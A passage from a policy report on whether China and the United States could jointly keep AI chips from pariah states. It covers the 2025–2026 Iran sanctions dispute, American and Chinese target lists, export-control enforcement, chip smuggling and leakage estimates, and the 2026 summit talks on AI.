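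The dispute has also disrupted committees that have nothing to do with Iran. In August the Council's ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 complained that it had still not chosen chairs for any of its committees for 2026, which they called the longest delay in the Council's history. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) traces the delay to the fight over the 1737 Committee. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for snapback "with implicit support from China". Russia blames the Europeans, saying they refuse any deal on chairs that leaves out the Iran committee. Either way, the dispute over Iran helps to explain why the 1718 Committee on North Korea, whose existence nobody questions, had no chair.

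#### The veto of September 2026

The Iran panel still had no members when its mandate came up for renewal in September 2026. On 17 September, nine days before the mandate was due to expire, the United States proposed extending it for a year. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that 11 Security Council members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the extension.

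In 2024 China abstained and let Russia alone veto the renewal of the North Korea panel. This time it cast its own veto, although Russia's would have been enough. This fits China's legal position, because voting to renew the Iran panel, or perhaps even abstaining, would have suggested that there was something to monitor. Fu told the Council that the American draft would "undermine the unity and credibility of the Council", according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

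The United States has since looked for a way to bypass the Council, as it did over North Korea. On 1 October, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States wanted a new multinational body to monitor sanctions on Iran.

On 7 December 2026 the Council met on Iran again, over Chinese and Russian opposition. Iran's deputy ambassador thanked both countries and called the Secretary-General's latest report a violation of the UN's mandate, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). Nothing in Press TV's account suggests that either side has changed its position.

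#### What the war changed

The war has made a compromise harder, because enforcing an arms embargo on Iran would now mean helping one side in a war that China condemns. It has also strengthened Beijing's political argument, since the country that most wants the sanctions enforced has twice bombed nuclear sites under international safeguards. It does not affect whether snapback was valid, because that depends on what the parties did in August and September 2025.

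The circulars that Niu traced follow a Security Council vote that Beijing accepts. Snapback involved no such vote, and China denies that it happened, so its ministries have no reason to issue a circular for Chinese exporters. Sedehi expects some other governments to use the disagreement as a reason not to apply the sanctions either.

### Wording that leaves less to dispute

Proposals for monitoring chips mostly address cheating, in which a party accepts a rule and secretly breaks it. In the dispute over Iran, China instead denies that the sanctions exist. If it similarly denied a ban on chip sales, inspectors could count every missing chip in China without settling whether the ban was in force. A government that denies an obligation also avoids the embarrassment of breaking it and can still call itself law-abiding.

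A chip agreement would create many opportunities for this. If the United States tightened its export controls on China, for example, China could argue that this broke the bargain and freed Chinese firms to sell to anyone. The United States could make a similar argument about a Chinese breach.

Better drafting could close the particular gaps that the Iran dispute exposed. These clauses are this report's suggestions:

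- **Earlier steps.** "A notice of violation takes effect after 30 days, whether or not the parties have used any other procedure." This would have removed the best argument against the E3.
- **The complaining party's own record.** "A party may give notice until it has formally withdrawn from this agreement." Accusations against that party would then need a separate complaint.
- **Expiry.** "A notice given before this agreement expires remains effective afterwards." Snapback came three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to end, which gave its opponents a date on which to declare the matter closed.
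- **Conduct during a dispute.** "All export bans continue to apply until the arbitrators have ruled." The agreement would name the arbitrators and give them a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

The second clause would be the hardest to negotiate. After the United States withdrew from the JCPOA, China would hardly let it accuse others of breaches while neglecting its own obligations. A compromise might let the accused party ask the arbitrators to suspend a notice if the complaining party had committed a serious breach.

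China may also reject an arbitration ruling. In 2016 it declared an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea "null and void", the same words it used about snapback. But it had refused to take part in that case, and it has a better record with trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, whose procedures it accepted when it joined. China would be more likely to obey arbitrators it had helped choose to decide a narrow list of questions.

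Even perfect wording cannot force a government to admit that it is bound. China voted for resolution 2231, and paragraph 11 was already fairly clear, but the resolution set no penalty for denying that it applied. China lost nothing by declaring that the Iran sanctions were no longer in force, because no benefit it received depended on them. A chip agreement could treat such a denial like the expulsion of inspectors and release the other party from its matching commitments. China would then have to weigh its Iranian customers against whatever it wanted from the United States under the agreement.

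## Which states should be denied technology: the dispute with Washington

China and the United States would have to agree on which buyers to refuse before they could jointly withhold AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "rogue actors", which echoes the "rogue states" of American policy in the 1990s, and Beijing has objected to that way of choosing targets for over twenty years. It would probably agree to refuse some of the buyers on Washington's lists without adopting the lists themselves.

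### From "rogue state" to export lists

Bill Clinton's administration made the term common in 1994. In Brussels that January, Clinton applied it to Iran and Libya while warning Europeans about missiles. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, soon wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about five "backlash states": Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The choice of states was political from the start. The list included Cuba, which had no nuclear programme, but not Syria, which had chemical weapons. The American scholar Robert Litwak later explained that Syria was left out because Washington wanted it in peace talks with Israel.

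In June 2000 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, replaced the term "rogue states" with "states of concern", as relations with some of these countries were improving. George W. Bush's administration brought the old term back, and in 2002 Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". His National Security Strategy that year defined rogue states as those that brutalise their people, ignore international law, seek weapons of mass destruction, sponsor terrorism and hate the United States. Other governments could not use the last criterion to decide on export licences.

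American officials who want to block a sale rely on lists, because "rogue state" has never been a legal category. The table shows the main lists as they stood at the end of 2025.

| American list | Countries on it | Is China on it? |
|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | No |
| Export embargo group (Country Group E) | The same four | No |
| Arms embargo group (Country Group D:5) | More than 20, including Iran and North Korea | Yes |
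| "Foreign adversaries" in technology supply chains | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela's Maduro government | Yes |

The secretary of state decides which countries to list as sponsors of terrorism, and the decisions have often reflected diplomatic aims. Washington took Iraq off the list in 1982, when it favoured Iraq in the war with Iran, and put it back in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It removed Cuba in 2015 and relisted it in 2021. In January 2025 Joe Biden moved to take Cuba off again, and Donald Trump reversed the decision within a week.

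### Beijing's objections

China's position that only the Security Council may name targets also suits its interests, since China can veto any proposed target. Washington can reply that the same veto protects China's partners, so waiting for the Council could mean never acting against them.

Beijing also argues that labels make negotiation harder, and events in North Korea lend this some support. In January 2005 the incoming secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called the country an "outpost of tyranny". The following month North Korea cited the remark when it announced that it had nuclear weapons and suspended its part in the six-party talks, which China hosted. But labels do not always prevent deals. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programmes in 2003 while Washington still listed it as a sponsor of terrorism. In 2008 Washington took North Korea off the list in return for steps to disable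 its main nuclear site.

The complaint about selectivity is harder to dismiss. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, to allow sales to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has built power reactors for Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, although other suppliers questioned whether the group's rules allowed the later ones. Each government has made an exception for a country it wanted as a partner, and each would probably seek similar exceptions for chips.

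#### Iran as China's evidence

Iran is China's best example of why it distrusts American judgement. When Trump left the JCPOA in 2018, international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Washington has since attacked Iran twice, both times without Security Council authorisation. The conflict has also hurt China. Washington has blockaded Iranian oil bound for China and sanctioned Chinese buyers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

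Trump replied that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not restrain Iran's missiles. He argues that the war is preventing proliferation. ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) reports that he told Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November that countries must cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, and added, "That's what we're doing in Iran." Washington can also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency board's finding on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, that Iran was in breach of its inspection obligations. China was one of three countries that voted against the finding.

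China has strong evidence that Washington doesn't reliably keep its promises, which matters for any chip agreement. That evidence is a weaker argument against withholding weapons technology from Iran, because American misconduct doesn't make Iran's enriched uranium less dangerous.

### What the two governments reported in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, where Putin joined them. The US and Chinese governments published different accounts of the first two meetings.

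| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Iran | Both leaders agreed Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon" | The leaders discussed the Middle East |
| May, North Korea | Both confirmed a "shared goal to denuclearize North Korea" | No confirmation; policy has "continuity and consistency" |
| September, Iran | Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, or should honour its commitment, depending on the news agency | Both agreed Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
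| September, North Korea | The leaders discussed it; no details | Not among the eight listed outcomes |
| November, with Russia | Text not released that day | A dialogue on preventing proliferation; no country named |

The American claims about May come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association compared them with Chinese statements and found that China had affirmed neither the claim about Iran nor the one about North Korea. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, later called for a quick reopening of the Strait of Hormuz while a ceasefire held, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*. Beijing was therefore willing to endorse the part of the American account that would help its own oil imports.

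On 18 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the claim about North Korea. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that Chinese policy was unchanged and urging the parties to address the "root cause" of the problem (Davenport, 2026, *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*). China may have agreed privately and wanted to spare North Korea embarrassment, but customs officers cannot enforce a private agreement.

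Even the American side used two versions on the same day, when the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of denuclearising "the Korean Peninsula" and the White House wrote "North Korea". Financial News' *Trump and Xi Reaffirm Goal of North Korea's Denuclearization* (2026) says China has traditionally preferred the wider phrase because it would also rule out South Korean nuclear weapons. It adds that Xi has stopped using even that phrase in recent years.

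#### The shift in September

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the sentence on Iran's commitment. Reports of the American text differ. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that both governments referred to a commitment, while Yonhap reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that the leaders had agreed Iran "can never have" a nuclear weapon.

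The two phrasings could lead to different policies. "Cannot have" is a limit set by outsiders, and Trump uses it to justify a war. "Should honour its commitment" refers to a promise Iran itself made in the NPT and again in the JCPOA, so China can support it without endorsing the war or the revived UN sanctions. It was still progress that China put its name to a sentence about Iranian nuclear weapons in September, but neither phrasing requires anyone to stop selling Iran anything.

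#### The November declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin promised only that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The text does not mention the war in Iran, although Trump said he had raised it that day (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026)). The three governments disagree about who caused the Iranian crisis, but they could all sign this sentence because it names no proliferator.

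The summit language on North Korea has weakened since Trump's first visit to Beijing in November 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017) reported that both presidents wanted "full, verifiable, and irreversible denuclearization" and would fully implement the UN resolutions on North Korea. Xi made similar commitments in public during the visit, and China was then enforcing the sanctions strictly. None of the 2026 summit texts mentions implementing those resolutions. For a chip agreement, that omission matters more than the choice between "North Korea" and "the Korean Peninsula", because implementation is what binds Chinese companies.

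### North Korea disappears from the texts

China's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 dropped the goal of denuclearising the Korean peninsula. A January 2017 white paper on Asia-Pacific security had stated that China was committed to that goal. The 2025 paper's passage on the peninsula calls for a political settlement and urges the parties to stop relying on deterrence and pressure.

Omitting the goal from the white paper did not formally change China's policy, and Guo's answer in May allows Beijing to say that it never abandoned the goal. But the omission was probably deliberate, since a government drafting a long document on nonproliferation is unlikely to forget a neighbour's nuclear programme. China most likely wanted better relations with Kim Jong Un, who refuses to discuss giving up his weapons. It did not drop the sanctions, whose trade bans do not depend on what a white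 paper contains.

Xi visited Pyongyang on 8 and 9 June 2026, three weeks after hosting Trump. The visit was his first in seven years and was timed to the 65th anniversary year of China's defence treaty with North Korea. Hwang (2026), in *Old Treaty, New Order*, interprets it as a deliberate upgrade of relations as rivalry between the United States and China grows.

Xi made four proposals, on political trust, practical cooperation, ties between the two peoples and strategic coordination. None dealt with nuclear weapons. China Military's *Xi, Kim hold talks in Pyongyang, pledge to advance China-DPRK ties* (2026) reports that he offered cooperation in trade, agriculture, construction, health care, and science and technology, along with exchanges between the two countries' police and armed forces. He also welcomed the full reopening of border crossings and the return of flights and passenger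 trains.

Jenny Town, who directs the research programme 38 North, thought denuclearisation was unlikely to have been on the agenda. She wrote that Kim had gained practical benefits "without either discussion of its nuclear program or seemingly the constraints of sanctions" (Town, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang*). She also noted that the two governments described the outcome differently, and she doubted that their leaders were close.

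The offer on science and technology tests the sanctions most directly. Resolution 2321 suspended official scientific cooperation with North Korea but exempted medical exchanges. It also allows work in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing if the 1718 Committee approves, and work in other fields if the government involved itself decides that it will not help the weapons programmes and notifies the committee in advance. A joint project in AI software could fall under this last exception, so Beijing might lawfully train North Korean programmers even though resolution 2397 forbids Chinese firms to sell them a server. If such projects begin, notifying the committee would show that China still takes the restriction seriously.

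### The campaign for peaceful uses

Besides objecting to American lists, China has promoted a general rule that security concerns should not keep poorer countries from civilian technology. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The nonbinding resolution expresses concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urges governments to promote trade in technology for peaceful purposes, without affecting their nonproliferation obligations.

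The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution, which they saw as an attack on the groups through which suppliers coordinate their export controls. China belongs to only one of the four main groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. China therefore has a direct interest in moving export rules to the General Assembly, where every country has a vote and developing countries are the majority.

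Beijing has made the same argument about AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. An agreement between China and the United States to keep chips from a list of developing countries would closely resemble the exclusive groups that China condemns.

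These statements also leave China room to accept a narrow ban. The peaceful-uses resolution preserves nonproliferation duties, and the 2023 initiative calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal groups. Beijing could present a narrow ban as a way to protect peaceful trade, especially if the same agreement promised other countries easier access to ordinary computing. Without that promise, it would have trouble defending the ban to the governments whose votes it has spent years winning.

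### Beijing's own targets

China does not apply its principle about the Security Council to its own export controls. Its Export Control Law allows the government to ban sales to particular countries, organisations or people, and to retaliate against countries it accuses of abusing export controls. The government has used these powers repeatedly since late 2024.

| Date | Target | What China banned |
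|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | United States | All dual-use exports to military users; in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium and antimony |
| 2 January 2025 | 28 American companies, mostly in defence | All dual-use exports to them |
| 9 July 2025 | Eight Taiwanese organisations, including aircraft and shipbuilding firms | All dual-use exports to them |
| 6 January 2026 | Japan | All dual-use exports to military users, or to anyone whose use would strengthen Japan's military |

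No Security Council resolution authorised any of these bans. China defends them on national security grounds, and several followed disputes over Taiwan. The ban on Japan came two months after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force.

In its notices against the United States and Japan, China banned direct sales and also threatened to punish companies in any country that passed the banned Chinese goods on to the forbidden users. American re-export controls work in much the same way. Beijing might answer that a country may choose its own customers, and that it objects to American rules for other countries' firms, but that defence covers only the bans on direct sales. China has also used these measures to negotiate, suspending the metals ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

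The Japanese case is encouraging in one respect, its speed. The January 2026 notice took effect the day it appeared because it applied an existing list to a new group of buyers, whereas the dual-use lists that followed UN resolutions came slowly. Beijing could bar a country from buying AI chips within a day if the chips were already on China's control list. Chinese law also allows temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years.

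But a prompt ban can still be poorly enforced, as the coal trade of 2016 showed. Beijing also has a stronger motive to weaken the Japanese armed forces than to keep a distant country from training an AI model. The bans show that China has the legal means to deny technology and is willing to use them against rivals, but not that it would use them against a friendly country.

### Where the lists overlap

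None of the four Chinese targets appears on an American list of pariah states, and Washington would never agree to deny chips to Japan, or to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Any state that both governments would agree to deny has to be outside those four. The comparison below is inferred from the two governments' positions, since neither has proposed a list of states to deny jointly.

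| Possible target | Why both might accept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda and Islamic State | The Security Council already requires states to deny them funds and other resources | Small cells can use front companies |
| North Korea | Resolution 2397 already covers computers | China wants good relations with Kim |
| Iran's nuclear weapons work | Both said in September that Iran should not build weapons | Dispute over which organisations do this work |
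| Iran as a whole | Little common ground | China rejects the revived UN sanctions |
| Cuba | None | China regards the US embargo as illegitimate |

Even the agreement on terrorists is incomplete. The United States treats Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist organisations, but they are not on the UN list and China does not ban them. The UN has listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, since 2002, while Washington removed it from one of its terrorism lists in 2020. When the Security Council lifted sanctions on Syria's president in November 2025, China abstained, citing concern about foreign fighters in the country, including Uyghurs. An agreement limited to groups on the UN list would avoid most of these arguments but would leave out groups that Washington considers dangerous.

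The most practical proof that Beijing and Washington agree would be a notice from China's commerce ministry that bans sales of AI chips above a stated performance level to North Korea and anyone buying on its behalf. Washington could publish a matching rule the same day. The notice would bind Chinese companies under Chinese law, and Beijing could describe it as carrying out resolution 2397 without using an American label. Another summit statement would not prove agreement, because each government could again publish its own version. A Security Council resolution would meet China's objection about authority, but Russia could veto it.

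Restricting chip sales to Iran would need a different legal basis, because China denies that UN sanctions on Iran have returned and would not cite them. China could instead cite the NPT, which forbids nuclear-armed members to help other countries build nuclear weapons. A notice on that basis could bar chip sales to named Iranian nuclear weapons researchers while allowing sales to Iranian hospitals and banks. The negotiators would still have to agree on the names, and front companies would be a constant problem.

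North Korea is the better place to start, since the notice would add nothing to China's existing obligations. If Beijing refused even that notice, Washington would have little reason to expect its help with Iran.

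## Would AI chips be easier to deny than oil, coal or missile parts?

AI chips would be easier to control than coal or oil when they leave the factory, but harder after the first sale. Few companies can make them, and each chip is valuable enough to justify numbering and registering it. But a smuggler can carry millions of dollars' worth in a small lorry, and a buyer can rent chips in another country without moving them.

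### The goods compared

The table is based on rough prices. China paid about $80 a tonne for North Korean coal in early 2017. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $40,000.

| Feature | Coal and oil | Missile parts and chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many mines, refiners and traders | A few firms for some items, dozens for others | A handful for the best chips; about ten Chinese designers |
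| What $3 million buys | A 39,000-tonne shipload of coal | Anything from a crate of sensors to a cargo of chemicals | Fewer than 80 B300s |
| Tracing | Papers and ship signals, both easy to fake | Serial numbers on some parts, none on chemicals | Serial numbers; possibly location reports from the chip |
| Substitutes | The same product from another seller | Older or civilian parts | More chips of an older or weaker type |
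| Resale | Only before use | Mostly before use | For years |
| Use from abroad | No | No | Yes, through rented computing |

Enforcement would be easier mainly because few companies make AI chips. To stop coal, a government has to watch every port and border road, but it can stop most new AI chips at a few factories. This is true even in China. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* covers about ten companies that design AI chips there, but many of them depend on the same suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, Huawei's rival Cambricon needs production slots at the chipmaker SMIC. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and South Korean companies dominate that market. Beijing could learn much about the industry's output from SMIC's records alone, but it would have to trust SMIC, which American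 officials accuse of supplying Iran's military.

AI chips' small size makes them easier to smuggle. Satellites can count coal ships at Nampo, but 80 B300s fit into ten servers, and the lorry carrying them looks like any other. High prices also attract skilled smugglers, since a 50% markup on those servers would earn about $1.5 million.

A large cluster is easier to find once it is running. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts day and night, including cooling, which is a lot for a country as short of electricity as North Korea. Chinese hardware would make the site more conspicuous. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a Huawei system that links 384 processors to make up for their individual weakness and draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent. But a cluster of 1,000 chips uses no more electricity than an ordinary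 factory.

AI chips can be resold after years of use, whereas coal is burned once and missile parts usually end up in a missile. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, and Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 at roughly half the H100's speed. A four-year-old Nvidia chip is therefore still worth smuggling, and data centres add to the supply of used chips whenever they replace their hardware. Countries enforcing a denial agreement would have to track each chip for most of its working life.

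#### Renting instead of buying

Nothing in the sanctions record resembles rented computing. An Iranian company with an account at a data centre in Malaysia could train a model there without any chip crossing a border, so customs inspections would not catch this. The data-centre operator would have to identify the customer and its owners.

The United States tried to close this gap for Chinese customers with a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if it serves companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo and its computing power exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". That limit equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already serve such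 customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that operators must check for direct and indirect ownership by people in those countries.

Renting helps enforcers in one way, because an operator that discovers an Iranian front company among its customers can close the account within minutes, whereas a government cannot get back smuggled chips it discovers in Tehran. A joint agreement that covered only exports would leave out rented computing power, which Chinese cloud companies, including Huawei's, also offer abroad.

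### What China makes and who might buy it

China now makes enough AI chips to supply a pariah state many times over, although it produces far less computing power than the United States and its partners. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s and Huawei's about 880,000.

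DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast 2.123 million high-end chips this year for all Chinese companies together, more than half of them Huawei's. That total is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, because Huawei's 1.5 million and the half million that Cambricon is aiming for would leave only about 120,000 for Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon and the rest. Cambricon may miss its target, or the counts may include different chips. The uncertainty matters more for a chip agreement than the total does, because outside estimates that may be off by hundreds of thousands of chips cannot be used to detect that 5,000 are missing.

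Most of these chips stay in China, where demand exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing is pushing domestic companies to meet up to 80% of the country's needs. For now, the shortage limits exports much as an export control would, because every chip Huawei sells abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. That effect will weaken as production grows.

Huawei is already looking for foreign customers:

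- **Malaysia** is considering Huawei chips for a state AI project worth $494 million, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had announced no decision.
- **Egypt** may have Huawei build a government data centre. Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, reports that Washington was preparing a competing offer.
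- **South Korea** was due to get Huawei's AI chips for the first time in late 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*.
- **Latin America** is a further possibility that Huawei's regional cloud chief raised in June, as Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported.

None of these buyers is a pariah, and their trade would probably remain legal under a joint agreement. But it would put Chinese chips in warehouses that Chinese inspectors do not control. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best model, it would get about 25,000. Those chips would be less than 2% of Huawei's annual output, but if someone diverted them, they would be more than enough for a substantial cluster.

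It is unclear whether Beijing requires a licence for such exports. Huawei openly seeks customers, which suggests that any such rule does not stop ordinary commercial sales. However, resolution 2397 already forbids sales to North Korea.

### What the rare-earth licences show

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are the best test of whether it can police its exporters when it wants to. Since April 2025, exporters of seven of these metals have needed a separate licence for each sale (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, so buyers could not easily go elsewhere.

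In May 2025 China's recorded exports of rare-earth magnets were 74% lower than a year earlier, and carmakers in several countries stopped production lines for lack of parts. Exports recovered once Beijing issued more licences. The fall was about as large as the one in China's recorded imports from North Korea in late 2017, but it took weeks rather than most of a year.

In December 2024 China banned sales to the United States of antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants. American imports of antimony products from Thailand and Mexico then rose sharply, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese metal through those countries. In 2025 several Chinese ministries ran a campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals. A Shenzhen court later convicted 27 people of smuggling antimony and sentenced the ringleader to 12 years in prison. No similar conviction is known in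 the cases of missile parts and chemicals for North Korea and Iran.

This makes it hard to argue that China can't enforce an export ban. It has licensing officials, customs officers and courts, and it can use all three within a year. But the antimony trade through Thailand and Mexico shows that even when China wants to enforce a ban, it loses track of goods after they reach a third country, which is where chips are most likely to disappear.

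However, almost nobody else could sell rare earths, so China restricted them to gain leverage over Washington. It is the weaker seller of AI chips and is trying to win customers from Nvidia. A denial agreement would require it to turn some of those customers away to help its rival.

Beijing also imposes and suspends these controls as it bargains. In October 2025 it announced much wider rules, the first to cover foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the next month after Trump and Xi met. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing could likewise suspend a chip ban whenever trade talks went badly.

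China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. More encouragingly, its ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing apparently treats some controls as bargaining tools and others as security measures. It might treat a ban on chips for terrorists as a security measure, but it would almost certainly treat a ban on chips for Iran as a bargaining tool.

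### How much leakage a chip ban could tolerate

A chip ban works if it keeps the buyer below the number of chips it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the factories covered by an agreement make one million chips a year and 0.5% of those chips reach a forbidden buyer. That buyer would get 5,000 chips a year.

| Chips the buyer needs | A known use of about that many | Leakage that supplies them in one year | Time needed at 0.5% |
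|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Half the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 | 0.1% | About 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | Somewhat fewer than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 | 1% | 2 years |
| 100,000 | The first version of xAI's Colossus data centre, also from 2024 | 10% | 20 years |

Epoch AI estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the biggest sites have grown well beyond 100,000 since 2024. A buyer who got only the 0.5% of chips that leaked would therefore be unable to compete on the most advanced models, but could still do most other things. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, completed the main training run of its V3 model in under two months with 2,048 Nvidia chips, and a buyer with 5,000 could run a downloaded model for thousands of users at once. An agreement meant to stop a terrorist group from using AI for hacking would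 fail even with leakage this low, which would count as excellent enforcement in the coal trade.

The computing power gained from smuggled chips depends heavily on their type. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Huawei chip of 2026 equals about 0.6 of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip equals almost four H100s. So 5,000 smuggled Huawei chips would equal roughly 2,900 H100s, and 5,000 Nvidia chips would equal about 19,500.

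By the same comparison, the United States has more to guard than China. If 0.5% of each company's 2026 output leaked, the leaked Huawei chips would equal 4,400 H100s and the leaked Nvidia chips 115,000, about 26 times as much. For the next few years, a forbidden buyer would gain far more from a lapse by American suppliers and their customers than from one by Huawei. China would matter mainly because it already has Nvidia chips on its territory, legally or not, and brokers who know how to move them.

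Leakage of 0.5% may also be optimistic. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, most likely about 140,000. This shows how many chips can get through when the receiving country has no wish to stop them. A pariah state would get fewer, because China is a far larger and richer market than North Korea, with thousands of companies that can hide a purchase.

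The losses would probably come in a few large batches rather than a steady trickle. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that its former executive Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. At $40,000 each, that sum would buy up to 300,000 chips, and diverting less than 2% of them would yield 5,000. A few careful checks on large distributors would therefore be more effective than random searches at the border.

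### What the 2026 talks cover

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but no known result of those talks covers chip sales to third parties or names a state that should not have the chips.

The plan closest to joint denial dates from the May summit, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement confirmed a dialogue but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Even a successful protocol on models would not test whether a chip ban could be enforced, because chips are physical objects and models are files that anyone can copy.

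In September the United States proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A week later both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The American fact sheet does not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments could agree to count a shipment of missing chips as one, though neither has suggested this.

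Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Each country can follow that principle without checking on the other's exporters, so the agreement requires far less cooperation than a chip ban.

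The talks still have some value for joint denial. Washington could use a working alert channel to send Beijing the names of suspected Chinese brokers, and Beijing's answers would soon show whether it takes these names more seriously than it took those from UN investigators.

### A policeman who is also a suspect

The American rule of November 2026 is based on an arms embargo list that includes China, Iran and North Korea. Under a joint agreement, China would help the United States deny chips to the other two while remaining on the list.

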